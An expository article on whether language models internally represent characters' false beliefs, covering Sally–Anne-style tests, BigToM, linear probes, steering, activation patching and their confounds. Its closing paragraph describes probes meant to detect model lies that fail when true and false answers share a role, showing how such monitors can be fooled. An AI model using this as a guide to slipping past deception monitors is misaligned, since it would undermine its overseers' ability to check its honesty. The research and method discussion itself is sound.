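# Internal representations of other agents' beliefs inside language models

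## What it means for a language model to represent someone else's belief

Psychologists use the Sally–Anne task to test whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone else. In the story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's true location instead of Sally's belief about it. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first test of this kind in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the Sally–Anne version in 1985, and 23 of the 27 typically developing children in their study passed, though most children under four fail.

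In a false-belief task, a character misses a change in the world, and the right answer is the character's outdated belief. Psychologists use this task as a standard measure of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to oneself and others.

A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can take the same test. A researcher gives it the story followed by "Sally will look for the marble in the" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "basket" or to "box". Strong models have been getting this right since about 2023, so some researchers have turned to studying the models' internal activity. They ask whether a model that answers correctly represents Sally's belief separately from the marble's true location. Here, "represents" means only that some pattern in the model's internal numbers varies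 with what Sally believes, and that the model relies on this pattern when it answers. Whether such a pattern represents belief in any fuller sense is a separate question.

### Why the answers leave the question open

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. They may mean that its answers match human answers, or that it reaches those answers by the computations that humans use. The paper illustrates the difference with the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and reaches for its own head. A robot programmed to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself. Research on internal representations looks for more than matching answers but does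 not require human computations, because a model could keep a separate record of another agent's belief and still compute it in a way that no human does.

The public dispute has mostly been about test scores. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. In the revised version of that study, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 newly written tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the stories from the first version. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it holds chocolate. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural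 Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six tasks, found that alterations like these lowered the scores, and concluded that the models were relying on shallow heuristics. Kosinski added control stories in which the character knows the truth, and these also lowered the scores. Newer models do better on Ullman's altered stories, but researchers still disagree about what that success means.

One of Ullman's alterations shows what a heuristic might look like. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then both come back. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman suggests that a model may have learned, from many Sally–Anne stories in its training text, the pattern that people look for things where they are not. But the story also says that neither man knows what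 happened while he was away, which may have contributed to the error, and when asked where Mark *will look*, the model gave the two locations nearly equal probability.

Careful test design can rule out some explanations for a model's success, but not all of them. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 192 passages in which a character either watches an object being moved or is out of the room. They mentioned both locations equally often and varied which came first. GPT-3 favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages, against 82.7% for people who had passed attention checks. But its predictions also depended on the wording of the last sentence. It leaned towards the object's old location, which fits a false belief, after "Sean thinks the book is in the", and towards the new one after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Trott and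 colleagues note that above-chance performance could mean either that the model implicitly represents beliefs or that the task is not a valid test of that ability.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) modified the transparent-container stories step by step to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often missed the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Such a model could fail Ullman's test and still track beliefs well once the story makes clear what the character knows.

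The tests themselves are also a problem, because companies can use new test items to update their models. Hu and colleagues point out that scores may then rise while the underlying computation stays the same. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach of animal research, where scientists rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning one at a time and combine several kinds of evidence. Anyone with a copy of a language model can also record and change any number it computes, a kind of access that animal researchers mostly lack.

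### What happens when a transformer reads a sentence

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in the smaller models. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each word position. The running vector is called the residual stream. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the rule as

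h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and F is what that layer computes. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, something that an early layer contributes can remain available many layers later. For the same reason, a researcher can intervene simply by adding a vector at some layer and letting the rest of the network run.

Most of the computation in a layer handles each word position separately, but attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each of the layer's many heads compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives every earlier position a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. For instance, when the model reaches the second mention of Sally, a head may copy information from the sentence in which she left the room.

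Information moves only forward through the text, so the vector at "basket" in the first sentence contains nothing about Anne's later move, whatever the layer. If the model represents Sally's belief as out of date, it must do so at a later word. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "basket" and "box".

The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations. Some of what they do is unrelated to belief. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues describe the induction head, a well-studied arrangement of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story contains "the marble in the basket" and the question ends with "the marble in the", this copying could produce "basket" even if no part of the network represented Sally's absence.

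### Labels for what Sally believes and what is true

To look for Sally's belief in the activations, a researcher needs examples with known answers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) paired short stories with statements about each story and gave every statement two labels. The protagonist label records whether the main character believes the statement, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story. For Sally, the labels are as follows.

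| Version of the story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is away during the move | The marble is in the basket | True | False |
| Sally is away during the move | The marble is in the box | False | True |
| Sally watches the move | The marble is in the basket | False | False |
| Sally watches the move | The marble is in the box | True | True |

The true-belief control is the same story, except that Sally sees the change and so believes what is true. Without this control, the labels can't distinguish belief from reality, because the two are exact opposites in the false-belief version. A method that had found only the true location could predict Sally's belief perfectly by reversing its output. World-state leakage occurs when an answer or measurement seems to reflect a belief but actually reflects the true state of the story world.

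Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle's view as the model's own. This is a reasonable shorthand when the model has understood the story, but the oracle label comes from the story's author, so it can differ from the model's view if the model gets the facts wrong.

The two versions differ in Sally's perceptual access, meaning what the story says she could perceive. Perceptual access usually determines what a character believes, but a character can also believe something without having perceived it. In another of Ullman's stories, a friend tells Sam that the bag with the chocolate label holds popcorn, and Sam believes it without looking inside. A signal in the network that recorded only "Sally was out of the room" would therefore not represent where she believes the marble is.

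All of this concerns first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. For the Sally–Anne story, Shapira and colleagues give the second-order question "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" The answer is the basket, as it is for the first-order question, so the plain story cannot distinguish a model that works out what Anne thinks Sally believes from one that works out only what Sally believes.

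### Four ways to look inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model as it is. It multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b),

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, a researcher might train a probe on several hundred stories to predict the protagonist label of "the marble is in the basket", and then try it on new stories. If it does well there, and the stories are well controlled, information about Sally's belief is present at that place in the network.

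The model may still not use the information a probe finds, a limitation that van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap. They also warn that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself from its training examples, which is a reason to prefer simple probes. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

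The other three methods address the causal gap by changing activations and observing the answer. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The direction often comes from a probe's weights or from the average difference between two sets of activations, and it is called a belief direction when it is associated with a belief label. For example, if a researcher adds a direction associated with "Sally believes the marble is in the box" while the model reads the ordinary story, and the answer changes from "basket" to "box", then the direction can influence the answer. But it might do so just by making the word "box" more likely in any context. To check this, the researcher can ask where the marble really is in a story where the correct answer is the basket. If steering changes that answer to "box" too, the direction is not specific to Sally. A large change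 can also produce activations that no real text would, so researchers compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the replacement numbers come from the model itself. For example, a researcher records the activations at one layer while the model reads that Sally is away, inserts them into a run in which she watches the move, and sees whether the answer switches from "box" to "basket". The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues measures the result as a fraction:

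effect = (P(patched) − P(recipient)) / (P(donor) − P(recipient)).

Here P is the probability of "basket", the donor is the run that supplies the activations and the recipient is the run that receives them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 0.9 in the donor run, where Sally is away, and 0.1 in the recipient run, where she watches, and that the swap raises the recipient's P to 0.7. The effect is then 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75, so the swap reproduces most of the difference in P between the two stories. How the researcher wrote the stories determines what information the swap could transfer. In this pair, it might transfer Sally's belief, or only the fact that she was away, from which later layers then compute the belief.

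Ablation removes or neutralises part of a network, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average value. If a researcher ablates one head and the model starts to answer "box" when asked about Sally's belief, but still gets the marble's true location right, that head was necessary for answering the belief question. If the model gets both questions wrong, the damage may be more general. If nothing changes, another part of the network may have done the same computation, because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, large models often carry out a computation redundantly or spread it over many components.

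All four methods require access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which the companies that make the strongest models rarely release. Most outside researchers have therefore worked with small open models. In 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the behavioural evidence on theory of mind as extensive, but the evidence from representations and interventions as sparse.

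## Writing stories that separate belief from reality and from shortcuts

Zhu and colleagues took their stories from BigToM, a collection of 5,000 test questions about what characters believe and do. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023) because many earlier tests had few items or lacked control conditions, which made it hard to tell why a model had failed.

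### How BigToM produces its stories

Gandhi and colleagues started from a causal template, a diagram of the causes and effects in a false-belief story. A character wants something, perceives an object and forms a belief about its state. An event then changes the object, and the character either perceives the event or misses it. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of the template, and the researchers combined them into stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor is busy. The story ends with either "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk" or "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk".

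GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and the researchers made 25 versions of each result by including different sentences. Some versions state that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. That sentence can bias the answer. Including it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99% to 91% in stories where the character sees the change, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of their tests. In other versions, a random event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap, so the milk stays the same whether or not Noor notices the event.

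A forward-belief question asks what Noor believes, given what she saw. A forward-action question asks what she will do, so the answer also depends on what she wants. For a backward-belief question, the story leaves out whether the character saw the event and describes her next action instead. For example, Mei spots an oyster, an octopus opens it and reveals that there is no pearl, and Mei then dives down to collect it. Her dive suggests that she still expects a pearl. People also find these questions hard, answering 82% correctly when the character knew the truth and 72% when she did not.

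When Noor doesn't see the swap, a model that overlooked it would still correctly answer "oat milk", but without tracking Noor's belief. Gandhi and colleagues therefore give credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. They estimate that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors and note that the sentences tend to have similar structures.

### Two facts that predict the belief label

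To train probes, Zhu and colleagues followed each version of the Noor story with one of two statements about the pitcher. This gives the same four cells as the Sally–Anne story. In the table below, w is +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and s is +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she did not.

| Version of the story | The pitcher contains | Oracle label (w) | Saw the swap (s) | Protagonist label (p) |
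|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | True (+1) | Yes (+1) | True (+1) |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | False (−1) | Yes (+1) | False (−1) |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | True (+1) | No (−1) | False (−1) |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | False (−1) | No (−1) | True (+1) |

In every row, p = w × s. Noor believes a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she did not. The protagonist label therefore follows from two simpler facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap.

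Suppose that a model's activations contain w and s but nothing about what Noor believes. A linear probe for the protagonist label would then compute a score aw + bs + c and predict "true" when the score is positive. To get all four cells right, it would have to satisfy these conditions:

- a + b + c > 0 (she sees the swap, almond milk)
- −a − b + c > 0 (she does not see it, oat milk)
- −a + b + c < 0 (she sees the swap, oat milk)
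- a − b + c < 0 (she does not see it, almond milk)

Adding the first two conditions gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no weights work. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of a pattern no linear classifier can learn. The probe can still get three of the four cells right. For instance, the score w + s − 1 fails only when Noor misses the swap and the statement is about oat milk. If the four cells are equally common, the probe's accuracy can be at most 75%.

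A linear probe that clearly exceeds 75% must be using something besides these two cues. That could be a belief the model has already worked out, or peculiarities of the stories. Zhu and colleagues happened to use 75% as the baseline in a statistical test of single attention heads, and their best heads exceeded it by only a few points. A non-linear probe is not limited to 75%, because it can itself multiply w by s.

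The ceiling also disappears if the probe predicts both labels at once. Zhu and colleagues trained such a probe to sort each example into one of four classes, which correspond to the four rows of the table. It computes a score for each class and picks the highest. With only w and s available, it could use these scores:

| Class | Score |
|---|---|
| Noor believes it, and it is true | w + s |
| Noor does not believe it, and it is false | −w + s |
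| Noor does not believe it, but it is true | w − s |
| Noor believes it, but it is false | −w − s |

In each cell, the correct class scores 2 and the others score 0 or −2, so the probe is right every time. It can predict both labels by reading w and s separately, so even 100% accuracy on the four classes does not show that the model has combined them into a belief.

The same problem affects steering. Zhu and colleagues steered along the probe's direction for the class "Noor believes it, but it is false". If the probe relies on the two cues, this direction points towards "the statement is false" and "the character did not see the change". Adding it might lead the model to process the story as if Noor had missed the swap, and later layers could then compute that she expects oat milk. The answer would change from almond to oat even though the direction did not encode Noor's belief. In that case,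 the same steering should also cause errors in stories where Noor does see the swap.

A third drink would separate belief from these cues. Suppose the coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk while Noor watches, and later replaces the almond milk with soy milk while she is away. The statements about oat milk and almond milk are both false, and Noor missed the last change, so w and s are the same for both statements, but she believes only the one about almond milk. Researchers can also predict *which* drink the character believes is there instead of using true-or-false labels, because w and s do not determine that.

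BigToM's random events address a narrower problem by exposing probes that rely on the words "does not notice." If Noor does not notice the musician, she still correctly believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, so such a probe would give the wrong label. A probe that detected whether her information was out of date would still give the right label.

Models can respond both to what happens in a scene and to what a character can see without combining the two. *CARD* (2026) tests four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on scenes that vary these two facts separately. In one example, a traveller crosses a gate while a character holds a lever either two or ten squares away, and the character can see only five squares. The models' answers about the character's belief followed what had actually happened, while their answers about the character's knowledge followed what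 the character could see. A probe might well find both facts in such a model, although the model does not combine them to work out the belief.

### Recency, copying and trigger phrases

In the Noor story, the pitcher actually contains almond milk, which is also the last drink to arrive. A model could therefore identify the true content by taking the most recent state, and a probe for the oracle label might detect only the most recent state. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote stories about colours in which this strategy fails. In a typical selective-visibility story, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model completes the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is blue. The stories randomly vary whether Carol sees the first painter or the last.

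Steele and colleagues report the difference in accuracy between these two orders, which they call the order gap. A model that always repeated the last colour would be right whenever the seen painter acts last and wrong whenever the seen painter acts first, so its order gap would be 100 percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion weights, got 87% of the stories right, but its order gap was 28 points. It was right almost always when the seen painter acted last and a little under three-quarters of the time when that painter acted first.

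The last coat of paint in these stories is also the cup's true colour, so a model that ignores Carol and reports the true colour produces the same order gap as one that repeats the last colour. Another set of stories by Steele and colleagues separates these two explanations. Each story directly states a character's belief and the true colour in random order, for example that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is actually red. The model then has to complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the actual colour.

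They also tested GPT-4o mini on stories that state what colour a character believes an object to be, then have someone paint it a different colour. When the character saw the painting, the model gave the new colour in 91% of cases. When the character did not see it, the model gave the stated colour in 84% of cases, even though the new colour came last in the story, so recency alone can't explain the result.

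Copying is a risk whenever the text mentions only one possible answer. A model can complete "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is" by repeating the only colour it has read. Steele and colleagues measured this effect in a 3-billion-weight model using second-order stories, in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. When the text mentioned both colours, the model scored 28%, below the 50% expected from choosing between them at random, because it tended to give the true colour. On a version with only one colour, it scored 94%. A researcher who used only that version would have wrongly concluded that the model could do the task.

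Base models, which have learned only to predict text, often need a few solved examples in the prompt before they answer such questions reliably. A model might also learn a shortcut from these examples, such as copying the colour from whichever clause contains "believes". Steele and colleagues therefore wrote the examples with different verbs and sentence patterns from the test stories, and accuracy did not change. An intervention they had fitted to stories with "believes" also still worked on stories with "reckons" and "is convinced", although they checked this in only one model.

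Trigger phrases are words that appear so regularly with a particular answer that a model can use them to answer without following the story. In BigToM's forward-belief questions, a model could choose the old state whenever the last sentence contains "not" and the new state otherwise. It would get both versions of the Noor story right, so giving credit only for correct pairs would not detect the shortcut. The backward-belief questions leave out the sentence about whether the character saw the change, but even people are often unsure of the answer.

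One way to test whether a model relies on a trigger phrase is to keep the phrase but change what it implies, as Ullman did with the transparent bag and the trusted friend. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) includes new versions of both stories, in which a box of toys is labelled "nike shoes". A model that has learned to report whatever is on the label would get both wrong. Another approach is to use the same words in every condition. Every selective-visibility story contains both "sees" and "not", so the model has to connect each word with the right painter.

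Plausibility is harder to control in realistic stories. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained to separate true from false statements may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. In the Noor story, the customer asked for oat milk, so oat milk may be the more expected content of the pitcher regardless of what Noor saw. Stories about colours avoid this problem because a cup is about as likely to be red as blue.

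Researchers can also test the probe itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which concerns how models explain people's behaviour, compares its probes with three controls: a probe trained on shuffled labels, a probe that uses activations compressed to 64 numbers, and a classifier that receives only word frequencies from the text. For one of its two datasets, the study also holds out whole types of scenario, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a familiar setting. The real probes consistently beat the probe trained on shuffled labels. They beat the word-frequency classifier at most layers in three of the five models.

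A word-frequency control would be less useful for the four Noor cells. A linear classifier could learn from the word "not" that Noor missed the swap, but it could not combine that with the statement to get the protagonist label. It would do badly for the same reason that a linear probe on w and s does, so outperforming this control would not show that the probe had found more than those two cues.

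### What three sets of stories control for

Some experiments need pairs of stories that differ in exactly one respect, and BigToM's realistic plots make such pairs hard to write. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the example of a story in which someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If the gate stays closed instead, the rest of the plot makes no sense. They therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of simple stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks, each of which researchers can change separately. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some versions add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character did not see it being filled.

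| | BigToM | CausalToM | Selective-visibility stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new values for the same object | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right answer if the character missed an event | The old state | "Unknown" | The colour the character saw |
| Order of events | Fixed | Swapped in some pairs | Random |
| How the text conveys access | One closing sentence | Sentences about who can observe whom | One sentence naming a seen and an unseen painter |
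| A shortcut that remains | Give the old state after "not" | Give the true content if the character has access | Give the colour used by the painter named after "sees" |

Nobody in CausalToM replaces a drink, so a character's belief is either true or missing. The stories work well for studying how a model connects a character, a container and its contents, which is what Prakash and colleagues used them for. But they can't show how a model keeps a false belief separate from the truth. The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by performing or observing an action, so the model doesn't have to supply that rule.

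The selective-visibility stories do include false beliefs, but their sentences hardly vary, so a model could solve them by finding the name after "sees" and copying the colour that goes with it. Steele and colleagues acknowledge the small number of templates as a limitation and present the stories as controlled tests of mechanism, not as a broad measure of ability. BigToM has much more varied content, but its order of events is fixed and its closing sentence reveals the condition. A result that holds for both kinds of story is therefore more convincing than one that holds for only one kind.

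### From what a character saw to what she believes

All three sets rely on the model to infer what a character believes from what that character could perceive. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this step separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, using eight models that included GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B. They used two existing benchmarks, ToMi and FANToM. ToMi contains short stories about people moving objects between containers, and FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave. The models first had to list who perceived what each story sentence described, or who heard each remark. The models averaged 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM, and most did about equally well whether or not a character ended up with a false belief.

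Jung and colleagues then gave the models the correct list of who had perceived what and asked the belief questions. The models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 72% and Llama-3 70B scored 32%, even though the list contained the information they needed. When the researchers deleted everything the character had not perceived, the scores rose to 99% and 98%.

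They concluded that the models were poor at suppressing irrelevant information. But deleting the sentence about the unseen move also usually leaves only one location for the object in the text, so the model can answer correctly by copying it. The high scores therefore don't show that the models could work out a false belief once the distraction was gone. Deletion also lowered GPT-4o's score on ToMi's true-belief questions from 85% to 66%.

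Newer results suggest that the hardest step in inferring beliefs depends on the model. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) reports tests of three Qwen models on household scenes. The smallest, with 4 billion weights, correctly recovered 93% of the facts about the household but only 34% of the facts about which character had access to what. When the researchers supplied the access facts, accuracy on beliefs rose from 49% to 60% for this model, from 60% to 69% for a 9-billion-weight model, and from 63% to 91% for a 27-billion-weight model. The largest model's main difficulty was working out who had access to what, whereas the two smaller models still got many beliefs wrong when given that information.

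## Training a probe to read a character's belief

Zhu and colleagues used BigToM stories to train probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights tuned to follow instructions. They probed the attention heads because these move information between word positions. In Noor's story, information about what she saw has to move from the last sentence to the statement about the milk.

### From story to probability

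The model reads a story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", with no question or instructions. The researchers record the output of every attention head at the last token of the statement. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each story-statement pair yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers. They then train a separate probe for each head.

For the protagonist label, the probe is a logistic regression:

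ŷ = σ(x·W + b).

Here x is the head's vector and W holds its 128 weights. The result, ŷ, is the estimated probability that Noor believes the statement. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss over N examples:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 if Noor believes the statement in example i and 0 if she does not. An example adds little to the loss when the probe gives the correct label a high probability, and a lot when the probe is confidently wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained another set of probes on the oracle label in the same way.

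Their four-class probes have a separate list of weights and a constant for each class, and convert the four scores, z₁ to z₄, into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)].

### What the probes found in Mistral-7B

Probes could read the oracle label from many heads, in nearly all parts of the network except the first layers. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads performed at chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The scores above 80% come from a single split of the data into training and validation sets. With 1,024 heads, some will do well on one validation set partly by luck, so the best scores tend to be too high. When Zhu and colleagues averaged over 100 random splits, no head reached 80% on the protagonist label.

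| Label | Chance | Best head, average of 100 divisions | Layers of the ten best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 97.8% | 13–15 |
| Protagonist | 50% | 78.3% | 10 |
| Both together (four classes) | 25% | 79.0% | 12–16 |

The best protagonist score is only slightly above 75%, the most a linear probe could achieve using only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. But a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of the four cells would normally score lower. Neither cue predicts the protagonist label by itself, so the loss is lowest when the probe gives both zero weight and always outputs 0.5. A head can therefore encode the oracle label almost perfectly and still be at chance on the protagonist label.

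The 78% in layer 10 probably reflects more than the two separate cues. The probe may be picking up a belief the model has worked out, or a peculiarity of the stories. It may also be picking up a weak combination of the two cues that the network's non-linear steps produce as a by-product and later layers never use. The signal may be weak partly because the text gives the model little reason to work out Noor's belief. There is no question, and the statement mentions only the pitcher.

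Separate cues explain the four-class scores more easily. None of the ten best four-class heads is among the ten best protagonist heads, so the ordinary protagonist probes on those heads averaged at most about 76.5% accuracy. But the best four-class probe got both labels right 79.0% of the time, so it got the protagonist label right at least that often. This small gap is what we would expect if the head carried the two cues separately, because only the four-class probe can combine them.

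Van Duijn and colleagues think the study as a whole, including its steering experiments, suggests that the models represent a distinction between self and other. The probe accuracies alone are weaker evidence for this.

Results vary between models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same method to LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as well as text, and found that many heads predicted the protagonist label accurately.

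Mistral also illustrates that a probe can find information a model does not use in its answers. A probe on Mistral's best protagonist head labeled 76% of false-belief examples correctly, but the model itself answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly.

### Choosing what to probe and how

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained probes on BigToM with 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They probed the residual stream instead of single heads because it combines the outputs of the attention heads and each layer's other components, and leads directly to the model's answer. This also takes far fewer probes, since Llama-2-70B has 5,120 heads but only 80 layers. A residual-stream probe can pick up information spread over several heads, but it can't show which head supplied it, and it has thousands of weights compared with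 about a hundred for a head probe.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tried both locations and reports particularly encouraging results for single heads. It studied what models themselves treat as true, so it doesn't settle which location is better for reading a character's beliefs.

Both belief studies recorded activations at the last token, the only position where they can reflect the whole story and statement. But the information may be stronger at an earlier word, such as "almond". Researchers can instead average the vectors over all tokens, or use EleutherAI's *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe was right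 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. They trained linear and non-linear probes to identify parts of speech and, for comparison, to predict random labels. Each word kept the same random label wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They called the difference in accuracy between the real task and the random one *selectivity*.

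| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising the random labels. Selectivity also depends on the activations the probe is given. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights.

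Zhu and colleagues also tried non-linear probes, with a hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. They suggest that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form. But a non-linear probe can combine the two cues itself, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model had combined them.

### Dividing the stories

The split between training and test examples matters especially in this design because each statement appears with two versions of its story. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both, but Noor believes it in only one. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that had memorised the statement's label would predict the oracle label correctly and the protagonist label incorrectly. Separating the versions this way would therefore raise oracle accuracy and push protagonist accuracy below chance.

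Probe accuracy on the protagonist's belief fell below chance in the early layers of all the models that Bortoletto and colleagues tested. They found the same when they reproduced the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, whose code replaces any score below chance with 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental details of its training examples. When they cut the probe's training on one model from 1,000 steps to fewer than ten, the scores returned to chance. The probe could have memorised statements that reappeared in the test set with the opposite label, which would explain why scores fell below 50% and not just to 50%. Keeping all versions of a story together in either the training set or the test set removes this possibility.

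The oracle label has another problem, even with a careful division. Many BigToM stories are about a mishap, such as a monkey eating the mangoes or a cat crushing the tomatoes. The true statement in these stories is the one that reports the mishap, so a probe might identify it without any information from the story. This could be one reason Bortoletto and colleagues could decode the oracle label from the first layers of most models, and with 95% accuracy even from a model with only 70 million weights. A classifier trained only on the statements would show how much of the accuracy comes from this cue.

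Researchers also need separate examples for choosing the best heads and for reporting results. *CARD* used 222 scenarios to train its probes and select heads, and another 222 for its final evaluation. It also repeated the training with three random splits of the first 222.

As a harder test, Zhu and colleagues trained new probes on ToMi, whose short stories about moved objects read very differently from BigToM's. The heads that did well on one collection tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86 between their four-class accuracies. This suggests that the relevant information is in similar places for both. However, both collections use stories in which a character misses a change, so the same two cues could explain the result.

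### What shuffled labels can rule out

A residual-stream probe has enough weights to memorise a small dataset. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained and tested new probes on randomly shuffled protagonist labels, and these probes scored at chance. They also reduced the number of weights by using principal component analysis to keep only the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which activations vary most. Probes trained on the reduced activations generally recovered most of the original accuracy, and with 100 or 1,000 directions, shuffled labels again gave chance results. The researchers conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief and not spurious correlations. For the Pythia models, accuracy on the real labels was too low for a useful comparison.

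The controls rule out a probe that succeeds by memorising its training examples. But the shuffled-label test is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a probe can reuse a memorised label whenever the same word appears in the test set. When labels are shuffled separately for each example, memorising them doesn't help with new examples, so even a probe with a perfect memory would score about 50% on those. Testing on new stories already gives much of this protection against memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a similar argument for leaving out control tasks when a simple linear probe is tested on words it has never seen. The reduced activations add evidence that the accuracy doesn't depend on having thousands of weights.

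Neither control rules out a probe that relies on a cue correlated with belief. If some detail of the wording correlates with the protagonist label, shuffling the labels breaks their link to that detail as well as to Noor's belief, so a probe that used the detail would also fall to chance. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, which may well include the cue. High selectivity therefore does not establish that the model encodes belief when a cue predicts the same labels, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes the property in question.

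Research on lie detection shows how easily a probe can learn a misleading cue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines a dataset in which every true answer came from a model acting as a normal assistant and every false answer from a model playing a character who denies facts. A probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting the role. When the study used the same role for true and false answers, several earlier probes failed. One had passed three other tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, yet it ranked most false answers as more truthful than true ones.

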